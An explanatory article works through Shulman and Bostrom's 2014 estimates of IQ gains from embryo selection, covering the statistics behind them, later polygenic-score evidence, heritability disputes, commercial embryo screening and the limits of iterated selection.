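# Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of IQ gains from embryo selection

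## What did Shulman and Bostrom estimate, and how did they get the numbers?

Embryo selection means testing the DNA of several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implanting the one that ranks best on a chosen trait. Fertility clinics have done this for years to avoid single-gene diseases. In the early 2010s, as large genetic studies began to find variants associated with intelligence, a few researchers asked how much the same procedure could raise IQ. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated the expected gain from picking the best of 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 embryos. Their estimates ranged from 4.2 points for the best of 2 to 24.3 points for the best of 1,000.

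Carl Shulman co-wrote the paper while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, according to MIRI's announcement of the preprint, *New Paper* (2013). Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their eight-page article, subtitled "Curiosity or Game-changer?", appeared in the journal *Global Policy*. They expected a modest form of selection to become feasible within five to ten years. They concluded that selection on its own would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, though gains could accumulate over several generations. They made an exception for stem cell-derived gametes, which are eggs and sperm grown from stem cells in a laboratory. If those worked in humans, a laboratory could produce several generations of embryos and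 select in each. The paper's table includes further rows for that case, with much larger numbers.

The five-to-ten-year forecast was reasonably accurate. Independent researcher Gwern Branwen dates the first birth after selection on several traits, each influenced by many genes, to mid-2020 in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis that builds on the paper.

### IVF, IQ and additive genes

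In IVF a doctor extracts eggs from a woman, and a laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for a few days. A clinic that offers genetic testing then takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and transfers the preferred embryo to the womb. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, put the typical yield of one cycle at only three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. Branwen thinks ordinary IVF has largely reached its limit on the number of embryos, because stimulating the ovaries harder endangers the woman. So the first two rows of the table might apply to a couple today. Choosing among 100 or 1,000 embryos would require eggs from another source, such as stem cells.

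Test makers scale IQ scores to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points. The SD measures how spread out the scores are. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the mean, which for IQ is between 85 and 115. A gain of 11.5 points, the paper's estimate for selecting the best of ten embryos, would move a child from the 50th percentile to roughly the 78th.

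The estimates rely on the idea that genetic effects are additive. At a place in the genome where people differ, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. The variant's effect is additive if each copy shifts the trait by the same amount, regardless of what else the person carries. IQ depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, and additive effects can be summed. The variance between people that comes from these sums is the additive genetic variance, and its share of a trait's total variance is the narrow-sense heritability. Heritability describes differences across a population, so a heritability of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of any one person's IQ is genetic and half environmental.

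To select embryos for IQ, geneticists first have to estimate how much each genetic variant affects it. They do this with genome-wide association studies, in which they compare the DNA of very many people with their measured traits, variant by variant. A polygenic score is the sum of an individual's copies of each variant, weighted by the variant's estimated effect. Geneticists usually grade a score by R², the share of the trait's variance that it captures. A perfect additive score for IQ would have an R² equal to the narrow-sense heritability, but real scores fall well short of that.

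### Where the 7.5 points come from

Shulman and Bostrom calculated the figures in their table by simulating 10 million couples, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). Each couple's potential children were spread normally around the parental average with an SD of 7.5 IQ points. For each couple, the computer draws the required number of embryos and picks the highest, and the table entry is the average over all couples. The gain is the difference between the best embryo and the average embryo of the same couple. Whether the child ends up above 100 also depends on the parents. The difference between the worst embryo and the best is twice as large as the gain, about 23 points for a batch of ten.

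The ten million couples are draws from a formula, so they make the estimates more precise but add no evidence about human genetics. The only genetic input to the one-round rows is the number 7.5, which has a short derivation.

A child's additive genetic value is the average of the parents' values plus a random deviation, because each parent passes on one of their two copies at each place in the genome, chosen at random. If the additive variance in the population is V and people choose partners at random with respect to the trait, differences between couples account for V/2, because the average of two independent values has half the variance of one. The children's generation as a whole has variance V again, so the random deviations, which make siblings differ from one another, must supply the other V/2.

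Now put in the numbers. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225. With a narrow-sense heritability of 0.5, the additive variance is 112.5, and the half of it within families is 56.25. The square root of 56.25 is 7.5. In one line:

SD among siblings = 15 × √(0.5 / 2) = 7.5 points

*Choose the best of your virtual children* calls a sibling SD of 7.5 points the conservative choice from a range of 7 to 11. Additive variation alone can't produce an SD of 11, since even a heritability of 1 would give only 15 × √(1/2), or 10.6 points. The 11 looks more like the spread of siblings' measured IQs, which also includes environment and luck. But 7.5 is low if heritability is above 0.5. Karavani and colleagues take 0.6 to 0.8 as the range for IQ, which would put the sibling SD between 8.2 and 9.5 points and the gain from ten embryos between 12.6 and 14.6. When people marry others like themselves, a couple's embryos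 differ less than the random-mating formula implies, which would reduce the gain, though Karavani and colleagues judge this effect to be small.

### The best of n draws

Once the SD is known, the rest is a standard statistics problem of finding how far above the mean the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution lies on average.

The difference between two independent normal draws, each with an SD of σ, is also normal, with an SD of √2 × σ. Its average size, ignoring its sign, is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The better draw lies half that distance above the midpoint of the two, which is about 0.56σ on average. With σ at 7.5 points, this gives the 4.2 points in the first row of the table.

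A blogger got nearly the same answer with coins in *My simulated sister is smarter than me* (2016), using four tosses because the number of heads has an SD of exactly 1 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Each of two siblings gets four tosses, and each head is worth 7.5 IQ points. The average difference between the siblings is 1.09 heads, or 8.2 points. Half of that is 4.1, compared with 4.2 in the paper.

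Larger batches require numerical integration, but the values are well known. Multiplying them by 7.5 reproduces every one-round row to one decimal place, allowing for rounding.

| Embryos | Expected best, in SDs above the mean | Average gain in IQ points | Gain per extra embryo since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 0.08 |
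| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 0.006 |

The last column shows how quickly the returns shrink. Going from one embryo to two adds as many points as going from 100 to about 500. Branwen explains that each new embryo is less likely to beat all the earlier ones, with the chance falling from one in eleven for the eleventh embryo to one in 1,001 for the 1,001st. The margin shrinks as well, usually to very little, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast.

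Karavani and colleagues approximate the same relationship by having the gain grow with the square root of the logarithm of n, the number of embryos. By this approximation, 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain of ten. This understates the difference. The exact expected values for the best embryo, 3.24 and 1.54 SDs above the mean, have a ratio of 2.1, as do the gains of 24.3 and 11.5 IQ points in Shulman and Bostrom's table. The correction is small, and returns still diminish as n grows. For a typical cycle of five embryos, which the table doesn't include, the best is expected to be 1.16 SDs above the mean, which would give a gain of 8.7 points.

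### What a weaker predictor does

The 7.5 points are the spread of the embryos' true additive values. A clinic never sees those. It sees a polygenic score, and it can select only on the differences that the score picks up. Replacing the heritability in the derivation with R² gives the general formula:

gain = (expected best of n, in SDs) × 15 × √(R² / 2)

Setting R² to 0.5 reproduces the paper's table. When Karavani and colleagues wrote in 2019, however, the best polygenic score for IQ explained only about 5 per cent of the variance. (Scores have improved since. Aporia's *a new polygenic score for intelligence* describes one that correlates at about 0.40 with measured ability, and so explains about 16 per cent.) At 5 per cent, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings is 15 × √0.025, or 2.37 points. Selecting the best of ten embryos then gains 1.54 × 2.37, or about 3.6 points,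 compared with 11.5 in the table. Selecting the best of two gains 1.3 points, and even the best of 1,000 gains only 7.7.

This weak score captures a tenth of the variance that the perfect one does, yet it delivers almost a third of the gain. This is because the gain is proportional to the spread of the predictions in IQ points, which is the square root of their variance. When the variance falls to a tenth, the spread falls to 1/√10 of what it was, or 0.32. The point had come up before publication in an online discussion, *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*. A sceptic there noted that a study of height had found only 15 per cent of the trait's genetic basis, and a commenter who was apparently Shulman replied that one should take the square root of "heritability explained" figures before judging what selection could do. By that rule, 15 per cent of the genetic variance gives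 39 per cent of the maximum gain.

The same rule makes later progress expensive, since doubling the gain takes four times the explained variance.

Karavani and colleagues tested the formula on simulated genomes. They took DNA data from 919 young Greek men, paired them at random into 500 couples, and simulated ten offspring for each couple using the ordinary rules of inheritance. Then they built scores of increasing strength by adding one chromosome at a time. The average predicted gain rose roughly in line with the formula. It reached about 3 points with the full score, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ, compared with the 3.4 points the formula gives. This is good evidence that real genomes, which parents pass on in large blocks, behave enough like the idealised normal draws the formula assumes. The test can't show whether living children would gain the predicted points,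 because the offspring were simulated.

Karavani and colleagues found "limited utility" and Shulman and Bostrom found potentially significant effects, but both papers used the same model with different inputs. Karavani and colleagues assumed five or ten embryos and a genetic score that explained about 5 per cent of the variance in IQ, and got a gain of 2.5 to 3 points. Shulman and Bostrom used up to 1,000 embryos and assumed complete knowledge of the additive variants.

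### A ceiling

The table's rows give the most that one round of selection could achieve if someone knew the effect of every additive variant exactly and if the heritability were 0.5. They are not a forecast of what a clinic could offer in 2014 or soon after, and there is reason to think Shulman didn't see them as one. In the online discussion, the commenter who was apparently Shulman estimated that using the best genetic study of the day to choose among ten embryos would add less than 3 points, but expected larger studies to increase that gain several-fold within the decade.

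Branwen also calculates an intermediate ceiling, the gain from a score that captures the full effect of the common variants on standard genotyping chips. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that these variants explain about a third of the variance in IQ. With ten embryos, the gain would be 9 points, close to the 9.4 that the formula gives (1.54 × 15 × √(0.33/2)). The rest of the 11.5 points would have to come from rarer variants that the chips miss. Halving R² also assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, which can only be checked with data.

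The entries are also averages, and individual children would vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues give the 95 per cent range for an individual as the predicted value plus or minus 1.96 × 15 × √(1 − R²). With a perfect additive score and a heritability of 0.5, that is about 21 points either way. Parents who picked the best of ten embryos under Shulman and Bostrom's ideal conditions would gain 11.5 points on average, but could still have a child who scored well below the score expected without selection.

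The table's figures also apply only if every chosen embryo becomes a child. In practice, the top embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and the parents then move on to the next one. When Branwen modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients, the estimated gain with a 2016 score fell from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. Most disputes over heritability would lower the estimate far less.

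### What a point is worth

To judge the social impact of IQ gains, Shulman and Bostrom needed to convert IQ points into outcomes people care about. For individuals they used earnings, much as economists do when they evaluate programmes for infants. In the earlier online discussion, a commenter who appears to be Shulman estimated that each IQ point raises income by about 1 per cent, and cited an analysis of programmes to prevent low birth weight. That analysis put the present value of each 1 per cent rise in a child's future earnings at roughly $3,000 to $14,000, depending on wage growth and the discount rate.

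On those figures, the ideal best of ten, a gain of 11.5 points, would be worth between about $35,000 and $160,000 per child, and selection with the weak 5 per cent score about $11,000 to $50,000. Branwen puts the added cost of selection, for parents already going through IVF, at $1,500 plus $200 per embryo in 2016 prices, or $3,500 for a batch of ten. That is well below either range, but losses between test and birth remove most of the benefit. After counting them, Branwen found that selection with a 2016 score lost $358 on the lowest estimate of what a point is worth and made $6,230 on the highest. The commenter in the discussion was also cautious, and thought that parents who discount the future at ordinary personal rates would not find selection appealing.

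Another participant in that discussion objected that some of the wage return is positional. If a higher IQ gets one child into an elite university instead of another, the child's family gains but society doesn't. The reply was that employers would stop paying for credentials that didn't track productivity. That answers part of the objection, but it leaves open how much of the 1 per cent adds to society's total wealth.

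Earnings also leave out benefits to other people, including those from innovation. Shulman and Bostrom describe human capital as "a major input to scientific progress", and a researcher's salary is a poor measure of what a discovery is worth to everyone who later uses it. If these wider benefits are large, an IQ point is worth more to society than it adds to wages, perhaps much more. That social value is also much harder to estimate, as the commenter conceded, and parents deciding whether to pay for a test have little reason to count it.

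## Do the genetic assumptions hold for a single round of selection?

Estimates of the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos run from about 3 IQ points to 11.5. Almost all of that spread comes from the R² used in the gain formula. Shulman and Bostrom in effect set it at 0.5, and Branwen set it at 0.33 for common variants. Sasha Gusev, a molecular geneticist and a leading critic of twin studies, used 0.14 in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Gusev took that figure from a large 2022 study of siblings and treats it as the upper limit for a score built from genome-wide association studies. The score available when Gusev wrote had an R² of only 0.049.

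| Estimate | R² | Average gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, all additive variants | 0.50 | 11.5 |
| Branwen, common variants among unrelated people | 0.33 | 9.4 |
| Gusev, common variants among siblings | 0.14 | 6.1 |
| Gusev, the score then available | 0.049 | 3.6 |

The formula reproduces every row. Gusev's 6 points came from simulating 100,000 families, so the two sides agree about the statistics.

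They disagree about whether 6 points is a lot. Gusev calls selection for cognitive traits "not very effective" and notes that one person's scores on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. The comparison is a little unfair, because retest differences go up as often as down and cancel out over many people, while a gain from selection would not. But it shows how hard a single family would find it to notice the benefit.

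### The first test against data

Karavani and colleagues tested the formula on real genomes. They knew of only two earlier attempts to estimate the gain, the 2014 paper and Branwen's analysis, and noted that both used "only mathematical modeling".

Among their simulated Greek couples, the predicted gain from ten embryos averaged 3 IQ points but mostly ranged from 1 to 7, because some parents carry more of the variants that can differ between their children. For height, the team also had DNA from 102 actual couples of Ashkenazi Jewish origin. They compared these couples with random pairings from the same group to see whether the resemblance between real spouses reduces the gain. The predicted gain from ten embryos was about 3 cm for both, so the resemblance made no visible difference, at least for height and in that older generation.

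The more direct test used 28 large families with grown children. The families had 9.6 children on average, and one had 20. Karavani and colleagues treated each set of siblings as a batch of embryos, picked the child with the highest score for height, and checked that child's adult height. The top scorer was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families. In 5 families the top scorer was shorter than the average sibling, and in others up to 10 cm taller.

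The results match the theory closely. When the researchers repeatedly cut the families down to seven children, the child with the highest genetic score was the tallest 31.5 per cent of the time. The model predicted 33.4 per cent, and a random pick would be right 14 per cent of the time. The average gain across the families was also close to the prediction. So the formula predicts average gains among real siblings well, and it correctly implies that the prediction will often be wrong for a particular family. IQ should be harder to predict than height, since the height score explained about a quarter of the variance and the IQ score less than a twentieth.

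Karavani and colleagues also estimated the IQ of a single child selected with a more accurate polygenic score. They assumed that the score explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ and that, together with the parents' IQs, it captures a heritability of 0.6. Under these assumptions, average parents who choose from ten embryos can expect a child with an IQ of about 106, with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125. Without selection, the mean is 100 and the range is 73 to 127. Much of the narrowing comes from knowing the parents' IQs. The selected child still has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 100.

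### Why estimates of heritability disagree

Twin researchers usually put the heritability of IQ at 0.5 or more, while Gusev's estimate from sibling data is 0.14. Researchers count different effects as genetic under the two methods.

In a twin study, researchers compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half. If identical twins are more alike in IQ, the researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. That works only if the two kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments. If people treat identical twins more alike and this affects their IQs, the method counts the effect as genetic. Twin models also count some interactions between genes and the family environment as heritability, as Gusev argues in a reply that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*.

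Other geneticists study unrelated people and test whether those who share slightly more DNA also have slightly more similar IQs. For years they could measure only common variants, so they missed the contribution of rare ones. Environment can also distort their estimates. People from the same region share schools as well as ancestry, and parents who pass on variants linked to education also tend to keep more books at home. Assortative mating, the tendency to marry people like oneself, also distorts the estimates by concentrating variants with similar effects in the same families.

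Comparisons between siblings avoid most of this, because the random genetic differences between siblings aren't linked to region, class or parenting. Embryo selection uses these same differences, so sibling estimates are the most relevant. But they are noisy, and researchers need an enormous number of sibling pairs to get a precise answer. Gusev's 14 per cent covers only common variants, so it isn't an upper limit for a score that uses rare ones.

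In the newest large study, *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a British research database. They included about 40 million variants, including rare ones with a frequency as low as 1 in 10,000. Together these variants explained 32.8 per cent of the variance in scores on a test of fluid intelligence. From the resemblance between relatives in the same database, they estimated a heritability of 40.5 per cent, and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Across 34 traits, the variants explained 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives.

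People on both sides of the dispute said the results supported them. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, published in The Infinitesimal, Gusev averages results across many traits from three methods, including this one, and gets a heritability of about 30 per cent. Twin studies of similar traits give 50 to 60 per cent, so Gusev concludes that twin estimates are inflated about twofold. The new heritability estimates for IQ and education were also suspiciously sensitive to correction. They were 48 to 61 per cent before any correction for ancestry or geography, and fell to 32 to 34 per cent as Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for where people were born. The estimate for height hardly changed. Nobody knows whether the final correction removed too little or too much.

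Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* sets out the opposing reading, that most of the missing heritability has now been found in the DNA and that a poor IQ test explains the low total. The UK Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. Its reliability, a measure of how far scores reflect a stable ability rather than luck on the day, is only about 0.61. Correcting for that raises the estimate to about 55 per cent. The blog's author accepts the correction but thinks the debate is still open. The study's heritability estimates were lower than those from twin studies for every trait, even white blood cell count, and neither bad IQ tests nor marriage patterns can explain that.

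Sibling evidence on total heritability doesn't settle it either. Astral Codex Ten cites only one such study of IQ, which found 75 per cent with a wide margin of error. For education, Gusev cites an analysis of about 80,000 sibling pairs that found 7.6 per cent, with a standard error of 9.5. It would be odd if IQ were so heritable and education hardly at all, given how much IQ matters at school.

The dispute over heritability matters less for a single round of selection than its intensity suggests. Selecting from ten embryos with a perfect polygenic score would add 12.1 points if heritability is 0.55 and 9.4 if it is 0.328. Even in Astral Codex Ten's most pessimistic scenario, where only 10 to 20 per cent of the variance is directly genetic, the gain is 5 to 7 points. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.5 is a defensible ceiling, but only if either the twin studies or the correction for the bad test is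 roughly right.

### The scores that companies sell

Several American start-ups now sell embryo scores, with published accuracy well above that of the scores available to Karavani and colleagues. One of them, Herasight, has a financial interest in reporting a high figure. It tested its cognitive score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank whose data it had not used to build the score. When family was ignored, the score correlated at 0.41 with the short reasoning test. Between siblings the correlation was 0.36, or 88 per cent as strong. At that correlation the score explains about 12.6 per cent of the variance, and the formula gives a gain of 5.8 points from choosing among ten embryos.

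Herasight then corrects for the test's unreliability, which raises the sibling correlation to 0.46 and the gain to about 7.4 points. A commentator quoted by Aporia reports that the company's online calculator gives about 7. The uncorrected gain of 5.8 points is just under Gusev's ceiling of 6.1, so much of the apparent conflict between Herasight and Gusev is about whether to apply the correction. In principle Herasight is right to apply it, because an embryo's genes affect its later ability, not its luck on a five-minute test. But the correction assumes that everything the short test misses is random error, so 7.4 is too high if the test partly measures a narrower skill.

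How well the scores predict differences between siblings is also disputed. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, a study from King's College London, found that about half of the predictive power of cognitive scores came from differences between families, which are useless for choosing among one couple's embryos. If a score explains 11 per cent of the variance among unrelated people, losing half of that would reduce the gain with ten embryos from 5.4 points to 3.8. Herasight's much smaller loss may reflect a better method, since it left education data out of its score. Outsiders can't fully check this, because the company keeps the details of how it built the score secret. One of the three scientists who reviewed its validation paper recommended rejection for that reason. The company did publish a comparison score built from public data, which supports its general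 conclusions but not the accuracy of its product.

An odder finding is another sign that geneticists don't yet understand these scores. Gusev cites an analysis of UK Biobank data in which the direct effects of variants on a person's cognitive ability correlated at −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. Taken literally, this would mean that variants that raise a child's cognitive ability tend to lower it when the parents carry them. Gusev doesn't believe this and suspects hidden confounding, some of which could end up in scores built from unrelated people.

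A rival company, Nucleus Genomics, advertises a larger number. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus's September 2026 model explains about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings, and the company calculates a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. That is the difference between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring embryos, so the gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points, close to Herasight's. The same month, the National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

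All these gains are calculated from data on adults and older children, and no company has yet measured the IQs of children born after selection. The figures apply best to people of European ancestry, on whom geneticists have built most scores. In an American sample, Herasight's score kept about 66 per cent of its strength among African American children and 59 per cent among East Asian American children, which would reduce the 7.4-point gain to between 4 and 5 points. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine decided in December 2025 that the evidence doesn't support offering polygenic embryo screening to patients. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports a similar position from the International Society of Psychiatric Genetics.

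### From ten embryos to one child

Most IVF patients never have ten good embryos. Karavani and colleagues note that 35 per cent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 per cent when she is 40. Choosing the better of two embryos still brings almost half the gain of choosing the best of five, so the statistics don't support the claim by Porneso, a doctoral researcher in genetics, that ranking needs at least five embryos because siblings are otherwise too similar. But Porneso is right that people who use IVF because they are infertile are the least likely to have many embryos to choose from. Selection would work best for fertile couples willing to go through IVF, perhaps more than once, in order to select.

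Losses of embryos between testing and birth shrink the gain further. After these losses, the expected gain for Branwen's two groups of patients was well under one point with a 2016 score. With a score worth 7.4 points under ideal conditions, the same patients could expect roughly 1 to 1.7 points, far below 11.5. Younger women with more embryos would gain more.

The economic case for embryo selection has improved more than the biological one. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen calculated that selection would pay for itself, even at the lowest estimated value of an IQ point, once geneticists had education data on more than about 237,000 people. Their samples passed 1.1 million people in 2018. Branwen also estimated that a perfect common-variant predictor would be worth $24 billion in the United States at the highest value of an IQ point. Yet Branwen expects simple embryo selection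 to remain "more or less trivial in consequences", because few people will choose IVF and the gain will never exceed about half an SD.

### Effects on other traits

Many variants affect more than one trait, so selecting an embryo for IQ also affects which other traits the child is likely to have. Variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. Autism and anorexia are exceptions, and Karavani and colleagues warn that selection for IQ would raise the risk of both. They point out that breeding for growth and milk has left broiler chickens and dairy cows with serious health problems.

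Education has a similar link with bipolar disorder. In one modelled case, choosing the best of ten embryos for education raised the child's risk of bipolar disorder about 1.4-fold. The absolute change is small, since a disorder that affects 1 person in 100 would then affect 1.4 in 100, and a shift of one eighth of an SD in the underlying tendency is enough to cause that rise. Companies that advertise lower disease risk benefit from the same effect, because a small shift can also produce a large relative reduction. In Gusev's simulation, selecting the best of ten embryos for low body mass index (BMI) reduced BMI by only about a point but cut the share of people above the cut-off for severe obesity by almost 45 per cent.

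The risk may also be overstated. Researchers usually estimate the links between traits from unrelated people, and some of those links come from marriage patterns or geography rather than from shared biology. If educated people tend to marry people with some other trait, variants for both will turn up in the same families even if neither affects the other trait. Such links should be weaker between siblings. Herasight looked for side effects in 20 psychological measures among American children and found no rise in autistic traits with a higher cognitive score. But that check compared unrelated children, so it can't show what would happen between siblings, and Herasight had a commercial interest in the result.

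Parents can reduce the danger by selecting on several traits at once, but each trait then improves less. Karavani and colleagues calculate that if parents give equal weight to seven unrelated traits, each improves by only 38 per cent as much as it would if selected alone, so a gain of 7.4 IQ points falls to 2.8. The total gain across all seven is still about 2.6 times what selection on a single trait would bring. This is why Karavani and colleagues can list selecting on several traits as a limitation while Branwen recommends it as the better strategy.

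### The five-to-ten-year forecast

Shulman and Bostrom's forecast pointed to 2019–2024. Companies began selling polygenic embryo screening in 2019, though for disease risks, according to nayafia's *What embryo selection can’t do (yet)*. That year, Karavani and colleagues judged that clinics could already profile embryos for IQ and that no American regulation stopped them from offering it. In 2021, Genomic Prediction announced the first birth from a polygenically screened embryo, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

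The technology arrived on the early side of the forecast, but companies took longer to openly market IQ predictions. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, about a year after the forecast window closed, and Herasight now offers cognitive scores as well. Some competitors still decline to offer them. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that Orchid calculates only health risks.

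## Could repeated selection in the laboratory add 100 points or more?

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten raises the gain only from 11.5 IQ points to 24.3. The much larger numbers in Shulman and Bostrom's table come from iterated embryo selection (IES), in which a laboratory breeds several generations of embryos before anyone becomes pregnant. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes the paper's four steps. Technicians test a group of embryos and pick those with the best scores. They take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom expect to take six months or less. They cross these to make new embryos, then repeat the cycle "until large genetic changes have been accumulated".

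| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 10, once | 11.5 |
| Best of 10, five generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, ten generations | under 130 |
| All additive variants optimised | 100 or more, but under 300 |

Shulman and Bostrom simulated only the table's one-round rows, and the other rows are rough upper bounds. Five gains of 11.5 points add up to 57.5 and ten add up to 115, so the limits of 65 and 130 are slightly higher than the sums. Shulman and Bostrom put "under" before these limits because of diminishing returns, but they didn't estimate how much the returns would diminish.

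### Who thought of it

MIRI dates its first description of the technology to 2009, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection* credits that work to Shulman. Sparrow described the same procedure in *In vitro eugenics* (2013), published in a medical ethics journal, and believed the paper was the first to discuss using it for reproduction. Branwen looked into the rival claims and concluded that two livestock geneticists, Chris Haley and Peter Visscher, were first, in 1998.

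Shulman and Bostrom took the six-month figure from Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, who estimated the length of each stage. Sperm take about 70 days to form in the body and might take half that in a dish. Eggs take about six months in the body, though a laboratory might speed this up. A new embryo needs 7 days before it can supply stem cells, and those need at least another 28 days to multiply. His total came to four to six months per generation, or 20 to 30 generations in a ten-year programme. At that pace, ten rounds would take between three and five years.

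### Why many small rounds beat one large batch

Each further point gained from a single batch requires a rarer embryo. To gain 57.5 points in one step, a couple would need an embryo 7.7 SDs above the average of its siblings, or roughly one in 100 trillion under a normal distribution. In IES, which Branwen compares to a ratchet, the best of ten embryos becomes a parent of the next ten. Those have a higher average, so another 1-in-10 result is enough to gain another 11.5 points.

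Repeated selection works because the random shuffling of genes that makes siblings differ happens again in every round. If the two parents are unrelated, the standard deviation among their offspring is about 7.5 points, however high the parents' own scores are.

Branwen illustrates the effect by dividing 48 embryos into different numbers of rounds. With a perfect score, picking the best of all 48 at once gains 2.2 SDs, or about 17 points. Eight rounds of six gain 76 points, and 24 rounds of two gain about 102.

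Those figures track only one line of descent, but every parent needs an equally well-selected mate. To avoid any inbreeding, an embryo produced after five rounds must descend from 32 different people. The laboratory would make 16 crosses in the first round, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. With ten embryos per cross, that is 310 embryos for a gain of 57.5 points. Choosing the best of 310 embryos from one couple would gain only about 22 points. Ten rounds on the same plan would need 1,024 founders and about 10,000 embryos, which is a lot of testing but not unreasonable for a large programme.

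### How high is the ceiling?

Repeated selection can't go on adding points once every embryo carries the best version of every gene. A simple model shows how far away that is. Suppose N places in the genome affect intelligence, all by the same amount, and that at each place half of all copies in the population are the better version. A person has 2N copies, so the number of good ones behaves like the number of heads in 2N coin tosses. The average is N and the SD is √(N/2). The best possible genome has 2N good copies, which is N more than average. Dividing by the SD gives its distance from the mean:

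N ÷ √(N/2) = √(2N) genetic SDs

For N = 10,000, the ceiling is about 141 genetic SDs above average. With a heritability of 0.5, one genetic SD equals 10.6 IQ points, so the ceiling would be about 1,500 points above average.

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, uses a rougher version of this argument and gets √N, or 100 SDs for 10,000 variants. Hsu, a physicist, suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann, at perhaps 6 SDs above the mean, would have had only about 600 more good variants than the average person, which would leave thousands that could still be improved.

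The ceiling depends heavily on how common the good versions are. In another of Hsu's examples, harmful versions are rare, and the average person carries 1,000 of them across the 10,000 places. Someone 3 SDs above average carries 900. Removing all 1,000 would therefore add about 30 SDs, or a little over 300 points, close to the outer limit in Shulman and Bostrom's table. The figure of 10,000 is uncertain, since the signal Hsu used to estimate it was smaller than the noise in the data. But large errors in N would not change the basic conclusion. Even if only 100 common variants mattered, √(2N) would be 14 SDs, or 150 points.

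Some possible genomes almost certainly have additive scores far above those of anyone who has lived. It is much less certain that such a genome would produce a correspondingly intelligent person.

### Do the effects still add up?

Phil Goetz raised this problem in October 2014 in *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He complained that biologists list genes as if each contributed independently, when the effect of one variant depends on which others a person has. Shulman replied that researchers could model such interactions with large datasets, and that additive effects account for most of the heritability.

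Another participant cited a study of height in about 253,000 people, which found that some 9,500 variants explained 29 per cent of the variance. Goetz suspected that a search through millions of variants could turn up 9,500 that did that well by chance. The reply was that variants had explained only 13 per cent when the sample was about half the size. Variants that matched height only by chance should not predict it better as the sample grows, and the researchers had also tested the variants in separate groups.

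Shulman was right about the people in those studies, but selection over ten generations would produce people unlike any of them. Hsu's explanation of why effects look additive shows why this is a problem. If 10 per cent of the copies of a gene are a rare version, 18 per cent of people have one rare copy and only 1 per cent have two. A straight line will therefore fit the data well even if the effect of two copies is quite different from twice the effect of one. The same is true of combinations of rare versions of different genes. Selection in favour of rare versions would make those combinations common, and studies of today's population provide little evidence of their effects.

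The danger is smaller if most rare versions are harmful, as Hsu believes. Selection would then favour versions that most people already carry. Sexual reproduction also gives some reason for optimism. It breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so natural selection mostly favours variants that help in many different combinations. Still, nobody has ever had the good version at all 10,000 places, or even close to that many.

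Extreme individuals provide a little evidence. Branwen describes a genetic study of Shawn Bradley, a 7-foot-6 basketball player with none of the usual disorders that cause extreme height. Bradley's polygenic score for height was 4.2 SDs above average. So an unusually large number of height-increasing variants can produce a very tall and athletic person. But Bradley is only one person, the researchers chose him because he was tall, and the score explained less than a quarter of the variance in height.

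Branwen thinks it reasonable to extrapolate to gains of 5 to 10 SDs, or 75 to 150 IQ points, but not further. Intelligence depends on things like brain size, the speed of nerve signals and the brain's energy supply, all of which have physical limits. Branwen calls anything beyond about 5 SDs "completely unknown territory" and suggests moving only a few SDs at a time, then studying the resulting children before going on. That would be much safer but would lose most of the speed that makes IES attractive, because each check would take much of a childhood.

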